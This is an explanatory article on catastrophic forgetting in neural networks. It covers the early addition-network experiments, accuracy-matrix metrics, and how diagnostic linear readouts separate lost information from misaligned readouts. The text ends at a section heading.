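# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: lost information and misaligned readouts

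## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting, or catastrophic interference, is a rapid, large drop in a neural network's performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. If a network learns to tell cats from dogs and then trains only on pictures of cows and horses, it will often fail to tell cats from dogs after a few passes through the new pictures. People seldom forget so much so quickly. Psychologists who used small networks as models of human memory described the problem in 1989, and it persists in newer networks. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) note in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on all the data every so often, even though this is expensive, because updating it on the new data alone does not work.

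Sometimes a network forgets a task because it has lost information the task requires. But its inner layers may also still carry that information, in a form that the last layer can no longer turn into right answers. An ordinary test doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

### The network and the task sequence

A network of this kind has two parts. The backbone, which is every layer below the last one, turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers h, called the representation. The last layer, called the readout or head, turns that list into one score per possible answer, z = Wh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b holds one offset per answer. The network gives the answer with the highest score. Output accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network gets right using its own readout.

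Training lowers a loss L, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the right answers. The symbol θ stands for all the weights, in both the backbone and the readout. Each training step computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights in the opposite direction: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size.

In a task sequence, the network trains on one dataset after another, usually without access to the earlier ones. Let L₁ and L₂ be the losses on the first and second tasks. While the network trains on the second task, its updates follow only ∇L₂. To a first approximation, a single step with learning rate η changes L₁ by −η∇L₁·∇L₂, so L₁ increases when the two gradients point in opposing directions. Right after training on the first task, ∇L₁ is close to zero, and the change in L₁ depends mainly on curvature. Moving the weights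 by δ away from the old optimum then changes L₁ by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L₁. At a minimum this quantity is never negative. It is zero along flat directions, and the updates might stay within those by chance, but no term in L₂ keeps them there.

None of this determines how large the damage will be. The many small weight changes that serve a new task do not mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one, as the 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues recounts. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had guessed in 1986 that they might, which would have kept the damage mild. The network is large enough to hold both tasks, since it learns both when training mixes examples of the two. Each step then follows ∇L₁ + ∇L₂, and the first term pulls the weights back whenever they stray from what the old task needs.

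### Separate heads and shared heads

How badly a network forgets depends a good deal on what the test requires. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts task sequences into three scenarios, using "context" for what most of the literature calls a "task".

In task-incremental learning, the network receives each test input with a label for its task. If one task is telling cats from dogs and another is telling cows from horses, the network only has to choose between the two animals in the labelled task. Networks for this scenario usually have a separate head for each task. In class-incremental learning, the network gets no task label and must choose among all the classes so far, which in this example are cat, dog, cow and horse. It has one shared head with an output for every class. In domain-incremental learning, the possible answers stay the same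 while the inputs change, as when a network learns to recognise objects indoors and then outdoors. The network again has one shared head, and every task uses the same outputs.

The choice of head determines which weights later training can change. With separate heads, training on cows and horses changes the backbone but not the weights of the cat-and-dog head. With a shared head, it changes both the backbone and the head.

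Van de Ven and colleagues ran all three scenarios on the same two sets of images. Split MNIST divides the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. Split CIFAR-100 divides a hundred classes of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over all tasks, for plain training on one task after another and for training on all tasks at once. The rows for guessing are calculated from the number of possible answers.

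| | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST, one task after another | 84.3% | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Split MNIST, all tasks together | 99.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Split MNIST, guessing | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Split CIFAR-100, one task after another | 61.4% | 18.4% | 7.7% |
| Split CIFAR-100, all tasks together | 78.8% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| Split CIFAR-100, guessing | 10% | 10% | 1% |

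The class-incremental accuracy for Split MNIST, 19.9%, is almost exactly what a network would score if it got the two most recent digits right and the other eight wrong. With separate heads, accuracy drops far less. The head may not explain the whole difference, because the guessing levels also differ and the networks trained on different losses, which may have given them different backbones. In the photograph experiments, the lower, convolutional layers were pretrained on another dataset and kept frozen, so all the forgetting in those rows arose in the two layers above them and in the readout.

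### The experiments of 1989 and 1990

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named the phenomenon in 1989, working with a network that did addition. The network, as described in Hetherington and Seidenberg's *Is There "Catastropic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989), had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of twelve, so 1 and 2 shared two units. McCloskey and Cohen first trained the network on the seventeen "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly. Then they trained it on the seventeen "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones.

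Accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after a single pass through the twos, and to 30% after two passes. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research, reports that it then fell to 20% within five passes, 1% after five more, and 0% by the fifteenth.

A second experiment copied a 1959 study of human memory by Barnes and Underwood. People in that study learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (*dax* with *regal*, for instance), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first pairings gradually and kept many of them. McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot nearly all of them, according to *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules* (2024). When McCloskey and Cohen trained the network on both lists together, it learned both easily.

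McCloskey and Cohen knew that new learning in such networks always disturbs old learning to some degree, and they distinguished "the mere occurrence of interference" from catastrophic interference. They objected that colleagues had treated the disturbance as mild or easy to avoid. From the start, "catastrophic" was relative to human forgetting, and no one set a threshold for it.

Roger Ratcliff independently reached a similar result in *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), which reports that "well-learned information is forgotten rapidly as new information is learned". Ratcliff trained networks to reproduce each item they studied, then tested recognition by checking whether they could still reproduce it later. He found a second problem, which has since had less attention. The networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either fell or fluctuated with further learning,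 although one would expect it to improve with study. Changing the network, giving it some prior learning and adding context signals all failed to fix the two problems.

French sums up both papers by saying that new learning "suddenly and completely erased" what a network had learned before. But the experiments showed only that the networks stopped giving the right answers, not that the earlier learning had been erased.

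### Savings

Hetherington and Seidenberg looked for what the adding network might still retain after training on the twos. They first rebuilt the network and got the same collapse. They kept 1+2 among the ones problems and 2+1 among the twos so that the sets no longer overlapped, which left sixteen ones problems. The network answered all sixteen correctly before training on the twos, but averaged 8.6 after one pass and 2.8 after five, even though the scoring was lenient. An answer counted as right if the network's output was closer to the pattern for the correct sum than to the pattern for any other.

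Hetherington and Seidenberg then borrowed a method from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in the 1880s had measured memory by how much faster a person relearns material that seems forgotten. The time saved on relearning is called savings. After forty passes through the ones and forty through the twos, they trained the network on a mixture of the ones and a new set, the threes. If the network had lost the ones entirely, it should have relearned them no faster than it learned the threes.

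Three passes raised accuracy on the ones from 12.5% to 86.3%, and five passes raised it to 97.5%. This quick recovery is weak evidence of savings on its own, because over the same five passes the network did about equally well on the threes, which were new to it. The better evidence comes from the first 25 passes, over which the network made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. A control network that learned both sets from scratch showed no such difference. The first network had therefore retained some of what it learned about the ones, though less than the quick recovery suggests. Hetherington and Seidenberg concluded that counts of correct answers may not capture everything a network has learned.

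They also used savings to criticize the experiment's design. Children's exercise sheets mix old problems with new, so children do not stop practicing the ones for good when they start the twos. When the network trained on overlapping sets, with old problems gradually phased out as new problems came in, it still got 91% of the ones right after 35 passes without them. Machine learning researchers now call mixing stored old examples into new training "replay". Replay reduces forgetting but does not explain what happens inside a network that trains without it.

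Savings are not universal. French reports that later work found networks in which the forgetting was not of this "shallow" sort, and describes a parallel in rats. The rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then 8 seconds, then 40 again, and they returned to 40 no faster than they had switched to 8. One reasonable reading is that learning the second interval had erased the first. Rats that had learned both intervals side by side could switch between them quickly.

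Relearning speed is an ambiguous test because all the weights can change during relearning. Fast relearning may mean that the representation still separates the old answers, or only that the weights are close to a good solution. To test the representation itself, one has to freeze the backbone and train only a new readout on top of it, called a diagnostic readout.

### The accuracy matrix

Most current work measures forgetting with a table of test scores. Let A(i,j) be the output accuracy on task j after the network has finished training on task i. Each row is a moment in the sequence and each column is a task. The diagonal entry A(j,j) is the score on a task right after the network has learned it, and the entries below it in the same column follow that score through the rest of the sequence. The forgetting of task j by the time the network has finished task i is

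F(i,j) = A(j,j) − A(i,j), for i later than j.

For a sequence of T tasks, researchers usually report the mean of F(T,j) over the first T − 1 tasks, leaving out the last because no training follows it. Some replace A(j,j) with the best accuracy the network ever reached on task j. The same difference with its sign reversed is called backward transfer. It is positive when later training has improved an old task, which seldom happens.

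Suppose task B has ten classes. Right after training on B, the network classifies 80% of B's test images correctly, but after training on several later tasks, it classifies only 30% correctly. Its forgetting of B is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points. Random guessing would give 10%, so the network still does better than chance.

Average accuracy at the end of training does not distinguish forgetting from a failure to learn. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues gives the example of one network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second, and another that does the reverse. Both average 50%, but the first network has forgotten everything and the second has failed to learn anything new. Only the full matrix distinguishes them. The forgetting score can also mislead, because a network that never learned a task well has little accuracy to lose on it. Some researchers therefore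 also compute relative forgetting, the share of the original gain that has been lost.

The score also offsets losses with gains. If later training makes the network get a hundred task B test images wrong that it used to get right, and a hundred others right that it used to get wrong, then F is zero. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Forgetting is Everywhere* that measures based on task performance mix the loss of old knowledge with improvements from new learning. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it can stay the same when a network's confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 55%.

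Finer scoring would fix these faults, but it would not show why accuracy fell. Two networks can lose the same 50 points on task B, falling from A(B,B) = 80% to 30%, for different reasons. In one, the images of B's ten classes may now produce representations so jumbled that no readout could separate them. In the other, the representations may still form ten distinct groups, but the groups have moved, so the old weights W divide them in the wrong places. A(i,j) measures only behaviour, so no metric computed from it alone can distinguish these cases.

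### A definition without tasks or accuracy

Sanati and colleagues replace the matrix with an approach that needs neither task boundaries nor a test score. They reason that a learner gets no new information from training on its own predictions, so if this training changes its predictions on average, it must have lost information it had.

For a classifier, the procedure runs as follows. Record the network's present predictions, q. Draw some inputs from an outside source such as a validation set, and label them by sampling from the network's own predicted probabilities. Carry out k ordinary training updates on these self-labelled examples and record the predictions again. Average the result over many such runs to get q*ₖ. The "propensity to forget" at time t is the divergence between the two,

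Γₖ(t) = D(q ‖ q*ₖ),

where D is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie.

The averaging matters because individual updates can change a prediction even when their average effect is zero. Suppose the network gives a picture a 70% chance of being a cat. Sampling will label it "cat" seven times in ten, which raises the 70% a little, and "not cat" three times in ten, which lowers it. In a self-consistent learner, these changes cancel out and the average stays at 70%. Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating, the ideal rule of probability theory for revising beliefs, has this property, so its Γ is zero at every step. The only other such rule they identify is to ignore new data altogether. Gradient descent lacks the property. They measured a positive Γ in regression, classification, generative modelling (learning to produce new samples that resemble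 the training data) and a game-like control task, even where the kind of data never changed. On a small class-incremental problem, Γ jumped at the boundary between tasks, as the older measures would suggest.

The definition differs from older views in two ways. First, a learner's parameters can change without any forgetting, whereas many researchers have treated any change in the weights as forgetting. A Bayesian learner's parameters shift with every observation, yet it loses nothing. Second, forgetting is no longer simply a defect, because a network of fixed size has to discard some information to take in more. When Sanati and colleagues varied the momentum and the size of a regression network, the versions that trained fastest forgot a moderate amount, more than the minimum.

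Γ cannot replace the 50-point drop as a measure of forgetting. It gives the rate at which a learner would lose information if it kept updating from its current state, not how much of task B the network has lost since learning it, and its absolute values can't be compared across domains. Γ is also still a measure of behaviour. Sanati and colleagues say explicitly that they exclude any part of a learner's state that never influences its predictions. If the network still separates images into ten clear groups but the readout no longer uses them, q does not reflect those groups.

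## How can a network fail an old task without losing the information?

A readout depends on the order of the numbers it receives. Each column of its weight matrix W multiplies the output of one particular unit in the backbone's last layer, so if the units are reordered, the weights multiply the wrong numbers. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a network that has one backbone and a separate head for each task. Shuffling the units that feed the heads makes accuracy collapse on every task, which is total catastrophic forgetting by the usual measure. But the backbone still produces the same numbers for each image, only in a different order, and shuffling the columns of W to match restores every answer.

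The argument proves only that output accuracy can collapse completely without the backbone losing any information. It isn't evidence about what happens in trained networks, because gradient descent doesn't shuffle units like this.

The same holds for many changes besides shuffling. Suppose later training turns every old representation h into Mh + c, where M is a matrix with an inverse and c is a fixed vector. The old readout now computes W(Mh + c) + b, which may be badly wrong. But a new readout with weights W′ = WM⁻¹ and offsets b′ = b − WM⁻¹c gives exactly the scores that the network used to give:

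W′(Mh + c) + b′ = Wh + b.

Changes of this kind include rotating all the representations, stretching them, and shifting them all in one direction by adding c. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace a sudden collapse in language models' recall of old facts to a shift that all the old representations share.

In a real backbone, the new representation is not necessarily a linear function of the old one, and even if it is, M may have no inverse. In either case, there may be no new readout that works.

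### A rotation and a projection

Suppose a backbone outputs two numbers, (x₁, x₂), and the old task has two classes, A and B, with two images each. After training on this task, the readout labels an image A if x₁ is positive and B otherwise, and it classifies all four images correctly.

Suppose later training changes the backbone but not this readout. In one network, the change rotates the points by 90 degrees, sending (x₁, x₂) to (−x₂, x₁). In another, it projects them onto the vertical axis, sending (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂).

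| | Before | After the rotation | After the projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image of A | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (0, 1) |
| Second image of A | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (0, −1) |
| First image of B | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (0, 1) |
| Second image of B | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (0, −1) |
| Old readout | 4 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right |
| Best new readout | 4 of 4 right | 4 of 4 right | 2 of 4 right |

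After the rotation, the A images lie above the horizontal axis and the B images lie below it. The old readout still uses x₁ and does no better than guessing, while a new one that uses x₂ makes no mistakes. After the projection, one A image and one B image are both at (0, 1), and the other two are both at (0, −1). Any readout, however complicated, must give both images at a point the same answer, so it gets one of each pair wrong.

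Output accuracy fell from 100% to 50% in both networks. The rotation caused only readout misalignment, so a few labelled examples of the old task are enough to refit the last layer. The projection caused pure information loss, so the backbone has to learn to tell A from B again.

A network can also fail an old task because its readout changed, even if its backbone did not. When tasks share a head, later training also changes its weights W, and rotating the readout by 90 degrees while the points stay still causes the same failure as rotating the points.

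Nor does every projection do harm. If the points drop onto the horizontal axis instead, both A images land on (2, 0) and both B images on (−2, 0). The network can no longer tell the two A images apart, but the old readout still labels all four correctly. "Information loss" in this context therefore means loss of what the old task needs, not of just any detail about the input. (*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies a similar distinction to single features, which may fade or overlap with others, or may turn away from the readout.)

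Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, propose a measure that separates the rotation from the projection without training any readout. Their "representation discrepancy" is the error that remains after the best linear map T has tried to carry the new representations back to the old ones:

D = min over T of the largest ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖,

where x ranges over the old task's training inputs. For the rotation, D is 0, because T can simply rotate the points back. For the projection onto the vertical axis, D is 2. The best T can do with the point (0, 1) is leave it halfway between (2, 1) and (−2, 1), where its two images used to be.

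A small D means that a new linear readout can do about as well on the new representations as on the old ones. A large D is harder to interpret. For example, the projection onto the horizontal axis has a D of 1 even though it does not harm the old task.

### Shannon information hardly changes

The standard mathematical measure of information comes from Claude Shannon. The mutual information between an input X and a label Y is

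I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. In the four-image example, A and B are equally likely, so H(Y) is one bit. The original and the rotated points both carry the whole bit, and the points on the vertical axis carry none of it. So far the measure agrees with intuition.

Shannon information is a poor measure of what real networks learn. By the data processing inequality, no computation on an image can increase its mutual information with the image's class. A network's representation therefore never holds more Shannon information about the class than the pixels did, and by this measure a backbone learns nothing useful from training.

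A network that fails an old task usually still holds all the information needed for it. In the review *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, Geiger (2020) explains that for almost all weight settings, most networks send different images in a dataset to different representations, so each layer holds as much information about the labels as the images do. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* that a deterministic network can keep information about its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its activations, even when deeper layers have fewer units.

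Earlier researchers had estimated how much information activations carry about the input by rounding the activations into bins, and they reported that this information falls during training. Goldfeld and colleagues showed that the estimates had in effect measured clustering. They fell because activations for images of the same class moved closer together and landed in the same bins. With small enough bins, the estimate converges to a constant fixed by the dataset.

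In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for transformers, the design behind most language models. With probability one, any two different prompts produce different representations at the last position, both in a randomly initialised model and after any finite number of training steps. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, and the result can fail if the weights are rounded to a few bits. But they also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same representation, and they wrote an algorithm that reconstructs the exact prompt from a layer's activations.

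This makes Shannon information nearly useless for studying forgetting. Fine-tuning on a second task is just more training steps, so a model that has forgotten the first task still has all the Shannon information about its prompts, as does a model that was never trained. If a prompt names a person, a big enough lookup table could map the untrained model's activations to the person's birthday, so by Shannon's measure the activations already contain it. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) reached a similar conclusion about BERT and ELMo, two early language models. Under a mild assumption, their representations hold exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence, so researchers who want to study "ease of extraction" have to define it first.

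An exact projection like the one in the table should therefore be rare, but an approximate one does almost as much damage. If later training shrinks x₁ a thousandfold, the points stay distinct and the full bit of information is preserved. But the distance between the two classes falls from 4 units to 0.004, and even slight variation that the new task adds along x₁ would be larger than that.

### Usable information

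*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an encrypted message. The message has as much Shannon information about its subject as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is nearly useless to anyone else. The paper therefore defines usable information relative to the computational limits of whoever is trying to use it.

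Choose a set V of permitted predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible label, and V must include the option of ignoring x. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log f[x](y) that any predictor in V can reach, where y is the correct label. Let H_V(Y|∅) be the lowest value that V can reach without seeing x. The usable information is the difference:

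I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

This quantity measures how much the best permitted predictor gains from seeing the input. If V contains every possible predictor, the formula gives Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, the data processing inequality no longer applies, and computation can create usable information, as decryption does. A backbone does the same when it converts pixels into a form that a linear readout can use. Later training can undo this conversion even if the Shannon information stays the same.

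In a third version of the four-image network, later training sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₁x₂/2, x₂). The A images move to (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the B images to (−1, 1) and (1, −1), so each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. The four points are still distinct, so the full bit of Shannon information survives. But no straight line separates the classes, and a linear readout can label at most three of the four images correctly. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, the usable information for linear readouts is zero, because they achieve the lowest average loss by giving every image a 50% chance of being A. A readout that can multiply the two new coordinates recovers the whole bit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding can contain a lot of information but little that is usable.

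"Lost" always means lost to a stated kind of readout. This third network has lost what it knew about A and B if the readout must be linear, but not if the readout can multiply its inputs. Kim and colleagues' discrepancy, which also allows only linear maps, is 2 here, the same as for the projection that merged the classes.

Most studies of forgetting use linear readouts and report their accuracy instead of a number of bits. Linear readouts are a good choice because the network's own last layer is linear, so they test whether replacing that layer alone would restore the old task. A much more powerful readout could learn the task on its own, so its success would reveal little about what the backbone had kept.

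Some of these studies describe forgetting in stronger terms than a linear test can support. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing Catastrophe*, describe whatever a new linear readout fails to recover as "irrecoverably" forgotten, and Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, call it "irreversible". A nonlinear readout might still recover some of it. Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, tried both a linear map and a simple nonlinear one to recover old features in an image classifier. The nonlinear map brought no significant gain, which suggests that linear tests may miss little in networks of that kind.

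How much information about an old task a linear readout can recover also depends on the layer. Trivedi and Melwani (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, trained linear readouts at four depths of one image network and found nearly all the decline on the first task at the deepest of the four. Linear readouts at shallower depths could still recover the information that the deepest one no longer could.

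### Names for the two causes

Researchers use a confusing number of names for the two causes. The table matches each name, in its usual sense, to the closest cause.

| Name | Usual meaning | Closest cause |
|---|---|---|
| Representation forgetting | Fall in the accuracy of the best linear readout on the frozen backbone | Information loss |
| Feature forgetting | Fall in accuracy that remains after training a new linear readout | Information loss |
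| Deep forgetting | Loss of linear separability between old classes in the representation | Information loss |
| Shallow forgetting | Fall in output accuracy that a new linear readout recovers | Readout misalignment |
| Accessibility gap | Accuracy of a new linear readout minus output accuracy | Readout misalignment |
| Spurious forgetting | Fall in a language model's performance while it keeps the underlying knowledge | No exact match |
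| Pseudo forgetting | Fall in performance because the old instructions no longer activate an intact ability | No exact match |

"Representational misalignment" here means a mismatch between a representation and its own readout, not between a model and a brain or between an AI system's goals and human values.

Several of these terms have a second meaning. Davari and colleagues define representation forgetting by the accuracy of linear readouts, so rotating the representation does not count. Kim and colleagues note that the concept is not yet well established and that others have used the term for any shift in the representation, which includes rotations.

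Two papers use "feature forgetting" in different senses. *Feature Forgetting in Continual Representation Learning* (Zhang, Dou and Wu, 2022) uses it for the degradation of a feature in an intermediate layer while the network trains on tasks that don't need it, so that the network has to learn the feature again later. The paper tested this on artificial tasks that alternated between two sets of underlying features. The first layer's weights moved towards a set when the current task used it and away when the next task didn't. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (Hess, Verwimp and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for the loss in accuracy that persists after a new linear readout is in place, and lists misaligned heads as a separate contributor to forgetting. Forgetting in the first sense doesn't always cause forgetting in the second,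 because a single feature can degrade without reducing the old task's accuracy if other features do the same job.

The trouble with "shallow forgetting" is arithmetical. Go back to the network whose output accuracy on task B fell from 80% to 30%, and suppose that a new linear readout scores 80% right after training on B and 65% at the end. Information loss then accounts for 15 of the 50 points, and readout misalignment for the other 35. Lanzillotta and colleagues introduce shallow forgetting as the part that a linear readout can recover, which is 35 points. But the formula they go on to give compares output accuracy before and after, which yields all 50 and so includes the deep forgetting. (French's 1999 review used "shallow" in yet another way, for forgetting that quick relearning reverses.)

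Trivedi and Melwani's accessibility gap is 65 − 30 = 35 points in this example, the same as the misalignment. The two match because both readouts started at 80%. If the new readout had started at 85%, 5 points of the final gap would have existed before the network forgot anything. Trivedi and Melwani also distinguish a level of "storage", which they test by reloading copies of the network saved after each task. The copies necessarily perform as well as they did when they were saved, so this test gives no evidence about the network that continued training. Filus and colleagues use "accessibility" more broadly, to cover both features that a linear map can restore and features that have become harder for any linear readout to detect, so in their usage a loss of accessibility can include information loss.

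The terms from language model research fit the idea of a misaligned readout least well. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) divide performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a given task. They formally define forgetting as spurious if performance on the old task has dropped but fine-tuning on data that shares no knowledge with that task restores it. Excluding shared knowledge prevents the model from relearning the old facts. But the fine-tuning can change every layer, so recovery doesn't show that the readout was at fault. Zheng and colleagues trace much of the fault to the bottom layers, including the one that first turns words into numbers. A model could meet their definition even if a new linear readout on its last layer recovered nothing.

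*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that the model can still do the old task, but the original instructions no longer trigger that ability. One of the paper's tests adds task-irrelevant text before or after the instruction without changing the weights.

Palit and colleagues distinguish a shared, reversible "loss of access" from a slow erosion of individual facts. This distinction only partly matches the one between readout misalignment and information loss, because some of the erosion comes from changes in the readout. When the new facts have the same possible answers as the old ones, training refits the readout weights for those answers to the new facts.

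## How does a diagnostic readout separate the two causes?

If a diagnostic readout succeeds where the network's own readout fails, the representation still carries the information that the old task needs. If it fails too, the information may be gone, or the new layer may simply have had too little data or training. The procedure has six steps:

1. Train the network on the task sequence and save a copy, called a checkpoint, after each task.
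2. Load a checkpoint and freeze its backbone.
3. Pass the old task's training data through the backbone and record the representation of each input.
4. Fit a new linear readout to those representations and their correct labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on old-task test data that played no part in step 4.
6. Repeat with a fresh readout for every checkpoint and every task.

The scores form a second accuracy matrix alongside the matrix of output accuracies, A(i,j). In the notation of Lanzillotta and colleagues, A*(i,j) is the accuracy on task j of a new readout fitted to the network as it stood after task i. Anthes and colleagues fit readouts for all tasks after every phase of training, including tasks the network has not yet been trained on. Those early scores matter because a readout can also use features learned on other tasks.

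Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using running averages of recent data. Freezing the backbone has to include these averages as well as the weights. If the layers stay in training mode during step 3, the old task's images shift the averages, and the backbone no longer matches the checkpoint.

Step 4 needs a lot of labelled data from the old task, which is usually no longer available when a network is trained on a sequence of tasks. The procedure can therefore diagnose forgetting, but it isn't a practical way to undo it.

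### Choices that can bias the result

A*(i,j) is the score of one readout, and a better-trained linear readout might beat it. A weak readout therefore makes misalignment look smaller than it is. Its effect on information loss is harder to predict, because information loss is the difference between two such scores. If the readout scores three points below the best possible at both checkpoints, the errors cancel, but if it does so only at the later one, the apparent loss is three points too high. Training the readout the same way at every checkpoint helps, but doesn't guarantee equal shortfalls.

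A diagnostic readout can fall short because it has too little training data. In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, a network learned ten tasks from CIFAR-100 with a contrastive loss, which pulls the representations of same-class images together. After the last task, a linear readout trained on the first task's full training set, 500 images per class, classified 70.4% of that task's test images correctly. A simpler readout, which used only five images per class and picked the class with the nearest average representation, scored 48.0%. Some of that gap comes from the simpler rule, but the first score is also closer to measuring what the representation contains, while the second is closer to measuring what a learner with a small memory could recover quickly.

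Testing on separate data is also essential when the training set is small. If a representation has 512 numbers and the readout trains on 50 examples, some linear readout will almost always fit those examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples would then be 100% at every checkpoint, however much information the backbone had lost.

Regularisation, usually a penalty on large readout weights, guards against this kind of overfitting but introduces its own bias. Suppose later training shrinks activations a thousandfold along the direction that separates two classes. A readout without a penalty can compensate with weights a thousand times larger. In a regularised readout, the penalty on such weights may outweigh the errors they would prevent, so the information appears to be lost. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) point out in *What Representational Similarity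 Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that rotations and shifts don't cause this problem. These changes leave the accuracy of a linear readout the same, even with a penalty on its squared weights, provided the readout has an offset term.

Stopping the readout's training early acts much like a penalty. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the data vary most, so a short run may miss information in directions in which they vary little. Papers differ in both training length and penalty. Hess and colleagues train their readouts for 100 passes with no penalty. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* uses 20 passes and a small penalty for its CIFAR-100 experiments. Lanzillotta and colleagues fit a logistic regression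 with a fairly weak penalty. Differences of a point or two between these papers may come from the readouts rather than the backbones.

The readout must also take its input from the layer just below the network's last layer to test whether replacing that last layer would restore the old task. Readouts on lower layers don't test this, and their scores differ even before the network learns a second task. In one image network from the 2022 probing paper, new readouts tested right after the first task scored 63.5% on the first block of layers and 85.8% on the last. A low score at an early block is therefore a sign of forgetting only if the same block scored higher before.

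Hess and colleagues also checked their results with a nonlinear readout, the k-nearest-neighbour method, which gives each test image the most common label among the 20 training images with the closest representations. It was less accurate than the linear readouts, probably because it is a less efficient classifier for these representations. The trends were the same, so their conclusions do not seem to depend on using a linear readout.

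Finally, the old and new readouts must choose among the same classes. Suppose a shared head gets 30% of task B's images right when it chooses among forty classes, and would get 50% right if limited to B's ten. A new readout that scores 70% when choosing among those ten beats the shared head's 30% by 40 points, but 20 of those points come from having fewer classes to choose from.

Hess and colleagues always have the readout choose only among the classes of the task being tested, because adding every class learned since would make the test harder after each task. Lanzillotta and colleagues train one readout over all classes if the network has a single head, and one readout per task if it has separate heads. Results from the restricted test are easier to compare across checkpoints, but the test hides a failure of shared heads in which the scores for newer classes grow so large that they exceed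 the correct class's score.

### The decomposition

For any checkpoint i later than j,

information loss = A*(j,j) − A*(i,j),

misalignment = A*(i,j) − A(i,j).

In the network whose output accuracy on task B fell from 80% to 30%, a new readout might instead score 82% right after training on B and 70% at the end. Information loss would then be 82 − 70 = 12 points, and misalignment would be 70 − 30 = 40 points.

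These add up to 52 points, but output accuracy fell by only 50. The extra 2 points are the new readout's head start, A*(j,j) − A(j,j) = 82 − 80. The new readout can have a head start because it trains on a fixed backbone, whereas the original trained while the backbone was still changing. Different training settings can also produce a head start.

To correct for it, subtract the head start from the misalignment:

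[A*(i,j) − A(i,j)] − [A*(j,j) − A(j,j)] = 40 − 2 = 38.

The two parts now add up to 50, the ordinary forgetting score. Their sum always equals this score because the A* terms cancel, leaving A(j,j) − A(i,j). In this example, information loss accounts for 24% of the forgetting and misalignment for 76%. Anthes and colleagues use the uncorrected difference, which correctly measures the present gap between the two readouts but includes any gap that existed from the start.

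The correction makes the two components add up to the total drop in accuracy, but it can't compensate for a poorly trained readout. If the new readout were trained differently, it might score 78% at the start and 70% at the end. Information loss would then be 8 points and corrected misalignment 42, even though the network is the same. The correction adds 2 points in this case instead of subtracting them, because the new readout started below the old one.

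A ten-class task from CIFAR-100 has 1,000 test images, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. In a single run, a head start or information loss of 2 points could easily be noise. Anthes and colleagues average over five runs with different assignments of classes to tasks, as do Hess and colleagues. A negative information loss can also be a real effect, because later tasks can improve the representation for an old one.

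If the network has a shared head, one can also separate changes in the readout's weights from movement of the representation by putting the readout saved right after task B back on the final backbone. If accuracy rises from 30% to 45%, changes in the readout account for 15 of the 38 points, and movement of the representation for the other 23. With separate heads, this swap doesn't change accuracy.

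### Procrustes alignment

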